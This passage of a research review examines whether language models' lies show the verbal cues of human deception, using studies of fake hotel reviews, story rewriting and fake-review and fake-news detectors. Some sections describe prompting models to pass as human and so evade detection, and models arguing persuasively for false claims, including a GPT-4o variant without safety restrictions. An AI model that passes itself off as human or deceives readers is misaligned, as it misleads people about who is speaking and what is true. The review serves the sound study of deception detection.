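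The finding that has held up best is that machine-written texts vary less than human ones in the traits inferred from them. In Giorgi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's reviews clustered tightly on most traits, while those by guests and hired writers varied widely. Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors*, extended the work to several collections of text and again found very little variation in the traits inferred from machine-written text. A typical machine text scored near the average on many traits at once, which few people do.

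In the data from Ignat and colleagues, too, GPT-4's reviews varied less than the real ones on every measure and in every language. Here the difference is partly due to the prompt, which included an instruction to keep style, tone and sentence structure consistent.

Low variety could help identify a model as the author of a large batch of reviews. It's much less useful for judging a single review, since many real guests also write average reviews. None of the psychological accounts of lying predicts low variety, and the reviews by people who lied about Chicago hotels varied about as much as those by people who told the truth.

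### How far an instruction can change the style

If these cues belong to a model's default style, different instructions should be able to change them. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with relationship advice in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*. People and GPT-4 advised a friend whose partner had cheated or was moving to another continent. Some instructions gave only the basic task. Others added that readers would try to guess whether a person or an AI had written the advice, and that the goal was to come across as human.

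The instruction to seem human made GPT-4's texts seem much more human but made no significant difference to people's texts. In the first experiment, readers' ratings distinguished GPT-4's texts from people's with an AUC of 0.83 under the basic instruction and 0.62 under the instruction to seem human. Two further experiments found similar drops, and in one of them, telling the model to avoid sounding like an AI worked just as well.

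Kleinberg and colleagues then ran LIWC on the advice from all their experiments, including some written by the later model GPT-4o. The table shows how the models' writing changed when the instruction asked for a human-sounding text.

| Cue | Change (d) |
|---|---|
| Long words | −2.47 |
| Analytic style | −1.30 |
| Positive tone | −1.06 |
| Emotion words | −1.03 |
| "I", "me" and "my" | +1.31 |
| Internet slang such as "lol" | +2.34 |

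These shifts are as large as many of the gaps between ChatGPT and the Chicago guests, and most go in the direction that would close them. The comparison is rough, because advice to a friend is a different genre from hotel reviews and the models were newer. But adding one instruction cut the emotion words by a full standard deviation without making the advice any truer, so someone who wants a fake hotel review with fewer telltale adjectives could presumably ask for one.

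Telling a model to pass as a person asks it to mislead readers about who is speaking, which is closer to a request to deceive than anything in the hotel studies. The self-distancing account predicts that a human liar would write "I" less often, but the models wrote it much more often, along with "hey" and "really sorry". Kleinberg and colleagues think the models may have an implicit idea of what readers take for human, and Jakesch and colleagues found that self-reference is one of the things readers trust.

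When told to seem human, the models still made almost no spelling mistakes, about one per 1,100 words compared with one per 140 for people. They switched to more common words, but average word rarity alone still distinguished their reviews from people's with an AUC of 0.92, down from 0.96. Readers made only limited use of word rarity as a clue.

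## A model's lies compared with its own truthful text

The hotel studies lacked truthful text by the model. With it, researchers can subtract the average for the model's true text from the average for its false text. In the notation of the hotel comparison, the authorship effect A cancels and only W, the veracity effect in the model, remains:

(b + A + W) − (b + A) = W.

A chatbot's habitual cheerfulness adds the same amount to both texts, so it drops out.

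Truthful text is hard to get from a model, because a model told to write an honest hotel review still has to invent the stay. Comparing that review with a deceptive one measures the difference between playing an honest reviewer and playing a dishonest one. Researchers can get closer to real truth and falsehood by having a model rewrite true and invented statements that people wrote, or argue for the right or wrong answer to a factual question.

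### Reviews and interviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour (2025), in *Master of Deceit*, started with two collections of people's truths and lies, one of online reviews and the other of transcribed interviews about their social ties. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o repeat the tasks both truthfully and deceptively, with personas in the prompts, and compared all the texts using LIWC.

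The models' lies were wordier and more formal than people's lies and used a more sophisticated vocabulary. They also referred less to other people and sounded less like natural conversation.

This design includes the missing group, but these findings compare machine lies with human lies. With V again as the veracity effect in people, that difference is

(b + A + W) − (b + V) = A + W − V,

so a large authorship effect could produce all of it even if lying changed nothing in either people or models.

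The wordiness, at least, looks like a general habit of chatbots. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for right or wrong answers in a quiz, assigned at random for each question. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, and people wrote 14. Claude also used longer words and sentences, as one would expect from Trinh and colleagues' description. These averages combine truthful and deceptive arguments, but the deceptive ones alone are unlikely to account for a fivefold gap in length.

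### Deception cues on request, in five languages

*Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) reports differences between truthful and deceptive text from the same model, Gemma 2, a small 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The model paraphrased texts from ten collections of human writing, each labelled as truthful or deceptive. It also wrote truthful and deceptive versions of new reviews and opinion pieces, in five languages and as a native speaker from one of six countries. For both tasks, the prompt asked for linguistic markers appropriate to truth or deception.

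The researchers then tested each of up to 75 features for a difference between the two versions. They report only differences with a p-value below 0.001 and an effect size r of at least 0.3, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The table shows how many collections of paraphrases and how many sets of new texts had some features that met both thresholds.

| Feature | Paraphrases (10 collections) | New texts (12 sets) |
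|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | Lies in 8 | Lies in 1, truths in 1 |
| Longer words | Truths in 7, lies in 1 | Truths in 1, lies in 1 |
| More adverbs | Lies in 2 | Truths in 2 |
| More "I", "me" and "my" | None | Truths in 5 |
| More negative emotion | None | Truths in 5 |
| More positive emotion | Lies in 2 | Lies in 2 |
| More present tense | Lies in 1 | Lies in 3 |

Some of these differences match the predictions for human liars. Gemma's deceptive paraphrases were simpler, as the mental-effort account predicts, and its new lies contained fewer first-person pronouns, as the distancing account predicts. Its use of the present tense fits another idea in the literature, that people narrate invented events in the present tense as they imagine them, but remembered events in the past tense.

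But the simplicity largely disappears when Gemma writes from scratch, and the difference in adverb use reverses. The negative emotion words appear in the truthful versions, which contradicts the guilt account but resembles the pattern in the Chicago hotel reviews and other human lies that call for a positive tone. In English and Dutch, Gemma's lies also address the reader more often, with phrases such as "you won't regret it!" that sound more like advertising than guilt.

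Gemma's lies also differed from its truthful text more than people's lies differ from their truths. Several features passed a strict test in Gemma's text, but when Papantoniou and colleagues applied the same test to the original human texts, only two of the ten collections had any feature that passed. This is what one would expect if Gemma were imitating a description of liars, since such descriptions list the cues but rarely include how weak they are.

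The instruction to use linguistic markers makes it more likely that Gemma was reproducing what it had learned about deceptive writing. A model that lies to sell a car has no such instruction, and its lies may show none of these cues.

Papantoniou and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to classify texts and name the cues behind each decision from a fixed list. Both often named pronouns and emotion words, though Llama sometimes named features that weren't on the list. Neither model used the cues effectively to tell truths from lies.

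Papantoniou and colleagues saw no noticeable variation between cultures in the texts Gemma wrote, even though the prompts specified a country. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores culture. Taylor and colleagues found an effect of culture on liars' pronouns, but it was so small that it would probably fail a test with a threshold of 0.3. Papantoniou and colleagues also used country as a proxy for culture, which they acknowledge is crude.

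Even the direction of a cue can depend on the model. In an earlier *ERCIM News* article, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis had GPT-3.5 and a Llama chatbot write about 30 reviews per model and language while posing as Americans or Mexicans. Positive emotion was associated with the truthful reviews and negative emotion with the deceptive ones, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. The samples were small, but a real effect of lying on emotion words should not reverse so easily between models.

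### Making true statements sound false, and false ones true

Pfründer and colleagues tested knowledge of the cues without asking anyone to name them. They had people and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrite short personal stories so that a classifier would change its label from truthful to deceptive or vice versa. A true story that sounds like a lie is still true, so the task mainly tests whether the writer has a usable idea of how lies sound.

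The real and invented stories came from Hippocorpus, and Pfründer and colleagues used only those that their classifier had judged correctly with at least 80 percent confidence. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length. People and Llama received the same instructions and had up to ten attempts per story. After each attempt, they received the classifier's verdict and confidence. After exclusions, the analysis covered 223 stories rewritten by people and 278 by Llama.

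| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true story read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make an invented story read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

People did about equally well in both directions, but Llama nearly always succeeded in one and failed in the other. After Llama rewrote the stories, the classifier labelled 96 percent of the true ones and 91 percent of the invented ones as truthful.

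After those rewrites, the classifier's AUC was still 0.77, but only 46 percent of its verdicts were correct. It still tended to rate invented stories as more likely to be deceptive than true ones, but nearly all the invented stories now fell on the truthful side of its cut-off. This pattern fits an authorship effect in which Llama's style makes every story seem more truthful without removing all the differences between true and invented ones.

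The results for the cues are similar. According to reality monitoring, a writer who wants to sound deceptive should lower the overall score and add words about thinking. The table shows the average change from the original to the rewrite.

| Measure | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
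| Words about thinking (percentage points) | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| Reading ease | −12.5 | −5.7 | −32.3 | −37.6 |

People changed the first two measures, the reality monitoring score and words about thinking, in opposite directions depending on the goal, as the theory predicts. Llama raised the score and cut words about thinking for both goals. It made slightly larger changes when it was supposed to make a true story sound false, in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

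Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working model of deception that they can't easily put into words. Their results give this some support, but only five of the 30 features they measured showed a reliable difference between people and Llama in how the goal affected the change, and even people changed reading ease in the same direction for both goals.

### What Llama changed

Pfründer and colleagues describe Llama's changes as signals of truth. The make-up of the reality monitoring score suggests a less interesting explanation. Their supplement gives it as

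score = sensory words + context words + emotion words − thinking words,

where context words are those about space, motion and time. Averaged over both goals, Llama's rewrites raised the score by 2.39 points. Sensory words rose by 0.59, context words fell by 2.05 and thinking words fell by 1.77, so the change in emotion words must have been

2.39 − 0.59 + 2.05 − 1.77 = 2.08.

The rewrites scored as more like real memories mainly because they were more emotional and contained less reasoning. Emotion words contributed over three times as much to the increase as sensory words did. Llama used fewer words to describe where and when the story took place, mentioned fewer specific times, and used less concrete language.

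ChatGPT's hotel reviews were also more emotional, more descriptive and harder to read than those by honest guests. Llama's rewrites had more positive words, more adjectives and longer words than the originals. A simple classifier using the 30 features could tell all of Llama's rewrites in the test set from the originals, but it was only 70 percent accurate on people's rewrites. In one example, a person toned down an exuberant story about waffles with a niece, and the classifier's label changed from deceptive to truthful. Llama's version added a line about creating "lasting memories", and the classifier still labeled it deceptive, by a narrow margin.

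The best evidence on this explanation comes from a control experiment in which Pfründer and colleagues had Llama paraphrase the same stories once each, with no mention of truth or deception. The classifier then classified 35.4 percent of the invented stories as true, compared with 53.8 percent after Llama's first attempt in the main experiment. It classified only 0.8 percent of the true stories as lies after the plain paraphrase, and none after Llama was instructed to make them sound deceptive.

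Pfründer and colleagues reasonably take the gap between 35.4 and 53.8 percent as a sign that Llama was attempting the task. But plain paraphrasing lowered the classifier's confidence that an invented story was deceptive by 32.0 points, and asking Llama to make the story sound truthful lowered it by 44.7, so most of the shift occurred even without that instruction. The instruction may also have led Llama to rewrite more heavily, adding more of its usual style.

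Some of the shift has nothing to do with style. The researchers chose stories on which the classifier was very confident, and almost any change to such a story is likely to lower that confidence. Suppose this effect, R, is equally large for true and invented stories, while Llama's style pushes both towards "truthful" by S points. Plain paraphrasing lowered confidence in the original label by 32.0 points for invented stories and 1.0 for true ones, so

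R + S = 32.0 and R − S = 1.0,

which gives R = 16.5 and S = 15.5. On these assumptions, the selection of stories and the model's style contributed about equally. The split is only rough, since confidence can't rise above 100 percent and true stories therefore had little room to look more truthful.

### Limits of the rewriting experiment

The experiment's results all depend on one classifier. It had an AUC of 0.86 on Hippocorpus stories, but only 0.61 on hotel reviews and 0.55 on opinions, so sounding deceptive here largely means sounding like an online worker who invented a story from a summary. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that people may have found quirks of this classifier through trial and error. However, the changes people made fit the theory.

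People also took more liberties with the stories than Llama did, and it is easier to make a true story sound false if the writer is willing to change it slightly. Independent raters judged how realistically each version followed from a summary of the original, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 for Llama's rewrites, 3.56 for the originals and 3.15 for people's rewrites. The researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites before the main analysis, which reduces this advantage.

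The main comparison used only Llama 3.3 and gave it no examples of truthful and deceptive stories, though a few might have helped it considerably. Two other models showed the same imbalance in preliminary tests. Google's Gemma 4 reduced the classifier's confidence in the original label by 46 points for invented stories and 10 for true ones, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 reduced it by 35 and 17. The gap was smaller for Qwen, so the size of the problem may depend on the model.

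The source texts were also written by people. A model that rewrites a person's story keeps the story's events, their order and many of the words, so the results may not apply to lies that a model composes itself.

### What readers notice

Another way to look for a veracity effect is to test whether readers respond differently to a model's true and false messages. Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, tested this with messages written by people and by GPT-3.5, in four experiments with 4,607 participants. Setionago (2026) covered the study for the psychology news site PsyPost in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*.

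In two of four experiments, people wrote short messages to persuade others of a claim or to attract attention. Some had to rely on information they believed to be true, some on information they believed to be false, and others could choose. In the other two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote messages under the same conditions. Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive and were more willing to share them, whether a person or GPT-3.5 had written them. According to Setionago, the false messages often made readers believe the claim less.

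Fay and colleagues measured readers' ratings, not the cues in the text, so this result does not show that lies by people and models share verbal cues. A message built on false information may be unpersuasive because the information is implausible, however confidently it is worded. Separating the effects of content and style would require false claims that are as believable as the true ones.

The quiz by Liu and colleagues partly allows for this, because some participants answered alone, and they got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy rose 12.2 points to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer, and fell 15.1 points to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Claude's false arguments therefore changed accuracy at least as much as its true ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. If Claude's false arguments contained an obvious verbal sign of lying,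 participants made little use of it at first, though Claude's influence when arguing for wrong answers declined as the quiz went on.

Text can also seem more truthful when a model wrote it, whether or not it is true. In an older experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media* (2023), readers were better at recognising true tweets when GPT-3 had written them and false tweets when people had, so they were more likely to believe GPT-3 in both cases. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* found that readers thought GPT-4o's messages were more likely to be true than lay people's. The classifier in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment also tended to label Llama's rewrites as truthful.

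### Whether models imitate human liars

If models imitate human liars, their lies should contain the same cues as human lies, and those cues should vary by genre in the same way. The evidence for this is weak. Gemma 2 used "I" less in several sets of new lies, but in one of the two human review collections with strong cues, the liars used "I" more, as did the hired writers in the Chicago hotel study. Gemma seems to have followed textbook descriptions of deception more closely than the fake reviews people write.

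Papantoniou and colleagues also trained several models to detect human lies and applied them to Gemma's new texts. If Gemma had copied human liars closely, these detectors should have caught its deceptive reviews. Except for one detector on the Italian reviews, their accuracy was generally close to the baseline or below it. The detectors based on Gemma did adequately on the opinion pieces. Gemma's lies may resemble human ones there, or the detectors may be picking up patterns that Gemma itself associates with lying.

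Llama's failure also counts against the imitation account. Its training text presumably contained many lies, and it received up to ten rounds of feedback, yet it almost never made a true story resemble the invented ones. However, invented stories by online workers are a minor genre, and a model might imitate con artists or fake reviewers much better. In that case, imitation would depend on the genre, and a detector would have no general set of cues to look for.

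The results fit better with a model that has learned descriptions of liars and can write to match them when prompted to. None of these experiments shows that a model does this when it lies without being told to.

### Honesty training as an explanation

Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama's failure comes from training. Developers who train a chatbot to be honest often treat honesty as factual accuracy. On this view, a model learns to treat deception as stating false facts and never learns how people sound when they try to create a false belief, so it can only produce text that sounds truthful.

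Honesty training is a plausible explanation, but it isn't needed to explain the control experiment. Llama made stories sound more truthful even when the prompt didn't mention truth or lies. Training for a pleasant, polished style would explain that, along with the extra positive words and adjectives. Honesty training can't have removed all knowledge of the cues either, since Gemma 2, which also had chat training, produced several of them when prompted for linguistic markers.

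Style alone doesn't explain everything either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments, models dropped much of their usual tone when told to sound human, so they can change their style when they have a clear target. Llama also had a target but missed it, probably because it has a strong default style and couldn't predict well what this particular classifier would label a lie.

A safety-trained model can still argue convincingly for something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. A version without its usual safety restrictions was as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version had very similar effects. The experiment measured persuasion and not verbal cues, so it doesn't refute Pfründer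 and colleagues.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) leaves open whether the differences between machine and human arguments come from the training text or from later feedback. Researchers could test Pfründer and colleagues' explanation by repeating the rewriting task with one model at several stages of its training, giving it the same examples of true and invented stories each time. If honesty training is responsible, the model's ability to make true stories sound false should drop when that training begins. If the ability drops after training that rewards only a pleasant tone, politeness is the cause.

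## Detectors trained on human lies, applied to machine-written reviews

Applying a detector trained on human lies to a chatbot's hotel reviews changes both the collection of texts and the kind of author. Changing the collection alone can make the detector much less accurate. Detectors trained on the Chicago hotel reviews do worse on reviews of New York hotels and struggle with reviews of doctors, even though people wrote all of these texts.

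### From one set of human lies to another

In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Riccardo Loconte and Bennett Kleinberg tested such a transfer directly. Their 1,042 participants each wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a speeding fine, and a deceptive version that would gain them an advantage. Someone with a speeding fine, for instance, had to pretend that another person had been driving. The participants then marked the lies in their deceptive versions. On average, lies made up about a third of the words in these versions, and more than a third of the lies drew directly on the participant's own experience.

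The researchers tested a language model that had been trained in an earlier study on people's opinions, personal stories and plans. It distinguished lies from truths with 79 percent accuracy on those texts, but with only 56 percent accuracy on the new accounts. It classified 76 percent of the true accounts as truthful, but also 65 percent of the deceptive ones. Training on the new accounts helped only a little. The best of seven detectors trained this way, a version of Meta's Llama 3, reached 64 percent accuracy.

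Some cues also pointed in opposite directions for different events. Lies about speeding fines scored higher for reality monitoring than true accounts (d = 0.62), perhaps because a driver who blames someone else has to explain who was where. Lies about cheating in an exam scored lower than true accounts (d = 0.52). A detector trained on the exam stories would therefore tend to classify the lies about speeding as true.

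The older model may have learned from the wrong lies. Velutharambath and colleagues asked whether there was anything general to learn about lies, using arguments labelled by what their writers believed. For the English part of the study, people in the United Kingdom read five pairs of opposing statements and picked the statement they believed most strongly, for example that camels store fat in their humps. They confirmed their choice, gave their reasons, and then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

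One participant who believed that camels store water in their humps had to argue against that belief, so the accurate explanation that the humps hold fat counted as a lie.

Velutharambath and colleagues tested more than 60 cues on the 804 English arguments, and none was significantly related to lying. The correlation between truthfulness and the use of "I" was −0.04 in these arguments, compared with 0.30 (equivalent to a d of about 0.63) in an older collection of opinions on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia.

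They also trained detectors on each collection and tested them on topics absent from the training texts. The table gives the accuracy of the best of four cue-based classifiers and that of a language model adapted to the task.

| What people wrote | Best classifier using cues | Adapted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on moral questions | 74% | 78% |
| Opinions on moral questions and descriptions of friends | 66% | 62% |
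| Plans for the coming week | 63% | 70% |
| Single sentences on any topic | 58% | 72% |
| Arguments labelled by belief | 53% | 53% |

Each collection had its own detectors, so these figures don't measure transfer between collections. But they suggest why transfer is hard, since what the detectors learn in one collection may be absent from the next. The bottom row comes from only 150 test arguments, so chance alone could move it by about eight points either way. But repeated tests on the other 654 arguments gave 48 to 52 percent, so a strong signal is unlikely.

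Velutharambath and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that people who set out to persuade write like debaters, whether or not they believe the argument. The subject may matter as much. Few people feel guilty about making false claims about camels' humps, and they have little reason to write "I" when arguing about them. People giving their own opinion on abortion are more likely to write "I believe", and they may drop the phrase when they argue for the other side. The researchers accept that their result could also depend on how they collected the arguments and which features they measured. The result is strong evidence against a universal set of cues, but weaker evidence about lies with serious consequences for the liar, such as losing a job.

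### A detector made from four cues

The second change is a new kind of author, in this case ChatGPT. The calculation below uses the averages for the Chicago hotel reviews to illustrate how a simple detector would classify ChatGPT's reviews. The detector is not a published system.

The detector uses the four cues that Markowitz and colleagues compared. For each cue it measures how many standard deviations a review lies above or below the honest guests' average, a number called z. It then weights each z by the d between lying people and honest guests, so that the cues which separate people best count for most:

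score = 0.13 z(emotion words) − 0.33 z(adjectives) − 0.40 z(analytic style) − 0.29 z(reading ease)

These weights are the best possible ones if the cues are independent of one another and equally spread in both groups. Honest guests average 0 on this score, and lying people average

0.13² + 0.33² + 0.40² + 0.29² = 0.37.

If the two groups are equally large, the best cut-off lies halfway between them, at about 0.18. Assuming bell curves, the detector would catch 62 percent of the lying people and wrongly accuse 38 percent of the honest guests. ChatGPT's reviews average

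(0.13 × 1.62) − (0.33 × 0.79) − (0.40 × 0.09) + (0.29 × 1.44) = 0.33.

The average ChatGPT review scores above the cut-off, so the detector flags it. Its score is nearly as high as that of the people who lied, but different features produce it, so the similarity doesn't show that the human cues carry over. Analytic style contributes most to the liars' score but almost nothing to ChatGPT's. Reading ease adds 0.42 to ChatGPT's score, which is more than the total, and the many adjectives in its reviews bring the score back down.

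Leaving out one cue at a time shows how fragile the verdict is.

| Cues in the detector | Accuracy on people's reviews | Cut-off | ChatGPT's average | Verdict on the average ChatGPT review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 62% | 0.18 | 0.33 | False |
| Without reading ease | 61% | 0.14 | −0.09 | Honest |
| Without emotion words | 62% | 0.18 | 0.12 | Honest |
| Without adjectives | 60% | 0.13 | 0.59 | False |
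| Without analytic style | 59% | 0.10 | 0.37 | False |

The five versions of the detector are almost equally good at classifying human reviews, so a developer who tested them only on those would have little reason to prefer one. But two of them classify the average ChatGPT review as honest. If ChatGPT's reviews varied as much as people's, the version without reading ease would flag about 33 percent of them as deceptive, compared with 39 percent of reviews by honest guests.

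The detector's verdict depends only on the four measurements, not on whether the text is true. If ChatGPT wrote an accurate description of the hotel's facilities in the same style, that text would also average 0.33, and the full detector would classify it as false. If ChatGPT were told to write shorter sentences, the detector could classify its review of an invented stay as truthful.

The exact scores are only a rough guide, because the d values are approximate and real cues overlap, since long words affect several measures of style at once. Detectors used in practice weigh thousands of words instead of four cues, as the classifiers that Ott and colleagues trained on the Chicago reviews did. Using more words doesn't solve the problem, because the weights still come from differences between two groups of people, and ChatGPT differs from both groups for reasons that the training data never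 included.

### Detectors that recognise the author

A direct test would be to train a detector on fake reviews written by people, then run it on machine-written reviews and on accurate text from the same model. Such tests seem to be rare. Papantoniou and colleagues came close by applying detectors trained on human lies to Gemma's texts. On the deceptive reviews, the detectors mostly did no better than the baseline.

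Far more work has gone into detectors that are trained to recognise machine-written reviews but are often called fake-review detectors. In 2022, Salminen and colleagues wanted a large set of reviews certain to be fake, so they had OpenAI's early model GPT-2 write 20,000, modelled on Amazon reviews. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) points out that this produced a collection of machine-written text, although the aim was to study fake reviews. Other researchers have since used the collection to test whether detectors can tell real reviews from fake ones.

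A detector trained on this collection can succeed by recognising GPT-2's writing. *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (2023) similarly criticises the approach for ignoring people who write fake reviews for money. A detector could score very well on GPT-2's reviews and still miss every fake review written by a person.

Later work also uses terms that blur the distinction between detecting lies and detecting machine-written text. Ignat and colleagues call their system a "deception detection model", but they trained it to distinguish hotel reviews written by GPT-4 from those written by people. The name becomes misleading if a booking site uses the system to decide which guests are lying.

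In *Detecting AI-enhanced Opinion Spambots*, Liyanage, Buscaldi and Forcioli (2024) started from the Chicago collection and used several models to generate fake hotel reviews. With enough training data, their classifiers detected the fakes with little difficulty, because the models tended to describe the same features of a hotel with the same attributes. This repetition has no obvious link to lying. A model that nearly always calls the staff friendly becomes recognisable over many reviews, including those of hotels where the staff really are friendly.

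Schäfer and colleagues avoid the confusion by treating the two tasks separately. They generated 78,724 reviews with six language models, using 50 prompts and 117 tones. Their human reviews date from before 2018, so that no chatbot could have written them. They sometimes asked the model to revise its review twice, adding spelling mistakes and mixed emotions to make it look human.

Their detector of machine authorship reached an F1 score of 99.98 percent on test reviews from this collection. F1 combines the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches with the share of the texts it flags that are machine-written. The detector's performance dropped on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from the RAID benchmark. Authorship detectors therefore also have trouble transferring to other datasets, even though the signal they detect is much stronger than any human sign of lying.

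### People and language models as judges

Readers without a trained detector have to rely on general ideas about what a fake looks like. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Weiyao Meng and colleagues found that such readers could tell real product reviews from fake ones 50.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance. According to Schäfer and colleagues, 288 people each read 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 machine-written ones in random order. Seven language models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then judged the same 50 reviews and also performed close to chance.

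Because people were sceptical of praise, they were especially likely to believe fake complaints. The models labelled most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. Meng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kovács as evidence that consumers often fail to recognise machine-written text, and that detectors may fail when the text comes from a model they weren't trained on.

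The study provides little evidence about whether people can spot a lie, because the fake reviews were all written by machines and the real ones by people. Someone good at spotting human liars might still have scored 50 percent.

Detail can mislead a model just as it can mislead a human coder who scores statements for reality monitoring. In *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (2023), ChatGPT classified 49 of 50 reviews written by a fake-review generator as human, citing their detailed product information. When it saw each fake next to a real review, it called both human in 46 of the 50 cases. That version of ChatGPT is now old, but a newer model could also learn the same reasoning from human advice about credibility.

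Models also tend to label human lies as truthful. When Velutharambath and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a simple prompt, it detected only 3 percent of the lies in the collection of moral opinions. Showing it four labelled examples on similar subjects raised its accuracy on that collection from 51 to 76 percent. On the arguments labelled by belief, four such examples left its accuracy at 49 percent.

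The instructions could even reverse the bias. Given detailed advice on deception, the small model Mistral-7B caught half of the lies in the moral opinions and accepted 90 percent of the truthful ones. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step first, it called 98 percent of the lies deceptive, but also 94 percent of the truthful opinions, so the higher detection rate does not show that it had become better at telling them apart.

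Mistral's explanations for its errors often equated factual accuracy with honesty, although its instructions were to judge the writer's intention. For example, it accepted a correct argument about fat in camels' humps because the facts were right, even though the writer believed the opposite. GPT-4o and a larger Llama model did not do substantially better than their smaller counterparts. Newer models may detect subtler patterns of style, but more factual knowledge won't help them in cases like this, because an accurate argument need not contain any trace of what its writer believes.

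### When a real guest uses a model

An authorship detector may flag a true review that a chatbot wrote from a guest's notes on her stay, but pass a fake one that a person wrote.

| Review | Is the stay invented? | Authorship detector | Detector trained on human lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest writes it herself | No | Passes it | Passes it more often than not |
| Model writes up the guest's notes | No | Flags it | Depends on the model's style |
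| Person invents it | Yes | Passes it | Flags it more often than not |
| Model invents it | Yes | Flags it | Depends on the model's style |

The table describes detectors used on the kind of text they were trained for, and both do worse on other kinds. *ChatGPT or Human?* (2023) provides the closest evidence on the second row. A classifier distinguished human reviews from versions rephrased by ChatGPT with about 79 percent accuracy, which was lower than for reviews that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt. Some of the original writer's content and wording presumably survives the rephrasing. If the errors were evenly divided between the two groups, the classifier would still flag about four in five honest guests who had used ChatGPT to polish their reviews.

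How much this matters depends on how many honest guests do so. Let f be the share of reviews that are fake, m the share of fakes that a model wrote, and h the share of honest reviews that a model wrote up. Even if an authorship detector never makes a mistake about authorship, the share of flagged reviews that are fake is only

f × m / (f × m + (1 − f) × h).

A 2023 study for the UK government, cited by Meng and colleagues, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on some kinds of shopping site is probably fake. Suppose that f is 0.1 and that models write half of the fakes (m = 0.5). If 2 percent of honest reviewers use a model (h = 0.02), about 74 percent of the flagged reviews will be fake. If 20 percent do, only 22 percent will be fake, and most of the reviews the site removes will be from honest customers. In both cases the detector also misses every fake that a person wrote.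 These values of m and h are hypothetical, but a higher h means that more honest reviews are flagged, however accurate the detector becomes.

A true review can also become partly false when a model helps write it. Schäfer and colleagues based their machine-written reviews on short summaries of real ones. In one summary, a car dealership kept a customer waiting for more than four days and the salesperson didn't take calls. The review that Anthropic's Claude wrote from it repeats these complaints but adds that the customer gave up and bought elsewhere.

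If a real customer had posted that review, most of it would have been true. The invented ending resembles the lies embedded in Loconte and Kleinberg's accounts, but the customer might not have noticed it, and in that case would not have been lying. An authorship detector would flag the whole review, including the true complaints. A detector trained on human lies would check for signs of a decision to deceive, which the customer may never have made.

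Checking purchases avoids much of this, and Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to mass fraud without such checks. A booking record would clear the guest who used a chatbot to write up her notes, but it would not reveal that the chatbot had made up a lemon scent or a friendly porter.

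## False news and false factual statements

Researchers can compare a language model's false news with true news written by the same model. They can't do this with first-person accounts of hotel stays, because a model has never stayed in a hotel.

### What detectors learn from false news by people

A style-based detector classifies an article by its wording, without checking its claims. Researchers build one by training a classifier on articles that fact-checkers have labelled true or false, much as others trained classifiers on hotel reviews.

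Such detectors have had some success with false news written by people. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers mostly credit this to changes in people's language when they lie. But true and false stories also tend to come from different writers and outlets. A newspaper has editors and a house style, while a site that invents celebrity gossip has other habits, which also show in its true stories. A classifier can do well by learning these habits, much as a classifier of Chicago hotel reviews could learn to tell TripAdvisor users from hired writers.

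*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study that supports this explanation. Potthast and colleagues found that style revealed the kind of outlet better than it revealed whether a story was true. Their F1 score was 0.78 for separating extremely partisan news from mainstream news, but only 0.46 for identifying fake news.

This shortcut depends on unreliable publishers writing their own stories. If a newspaper and a gossip site both write with the same chatbot, much of the difference in their styles may disappear.

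### True and false text by the same model

Schuster and colleagues ran the first clear test of this problem. They used Grover, a 2019 language model trained on news, and a detector built from the same model. They retrained the detector for each task.

For their first dataset, they gave Grover articles from CNN, each followed by a question about the article, and kept the first sentence of its reply. One article was about a tax on grain exports in Argentina. Grover correctly wrote that farmers said the tax affected them. When asked who had appealed for dialogue, it named an opponent of the president, but the president herself had made the appeal. The researchers discarded the 29 percent of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. They also deleted the sentence with the real answer from each article so that the detector couldn't check Grover's answer against it.

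The second dataset contains *New York Times* articles with statements reversed. Some instances of "not" or "no" were deleted, and the same number were inserted elsewhere, in plausible places chosen using another model, GPT-2.

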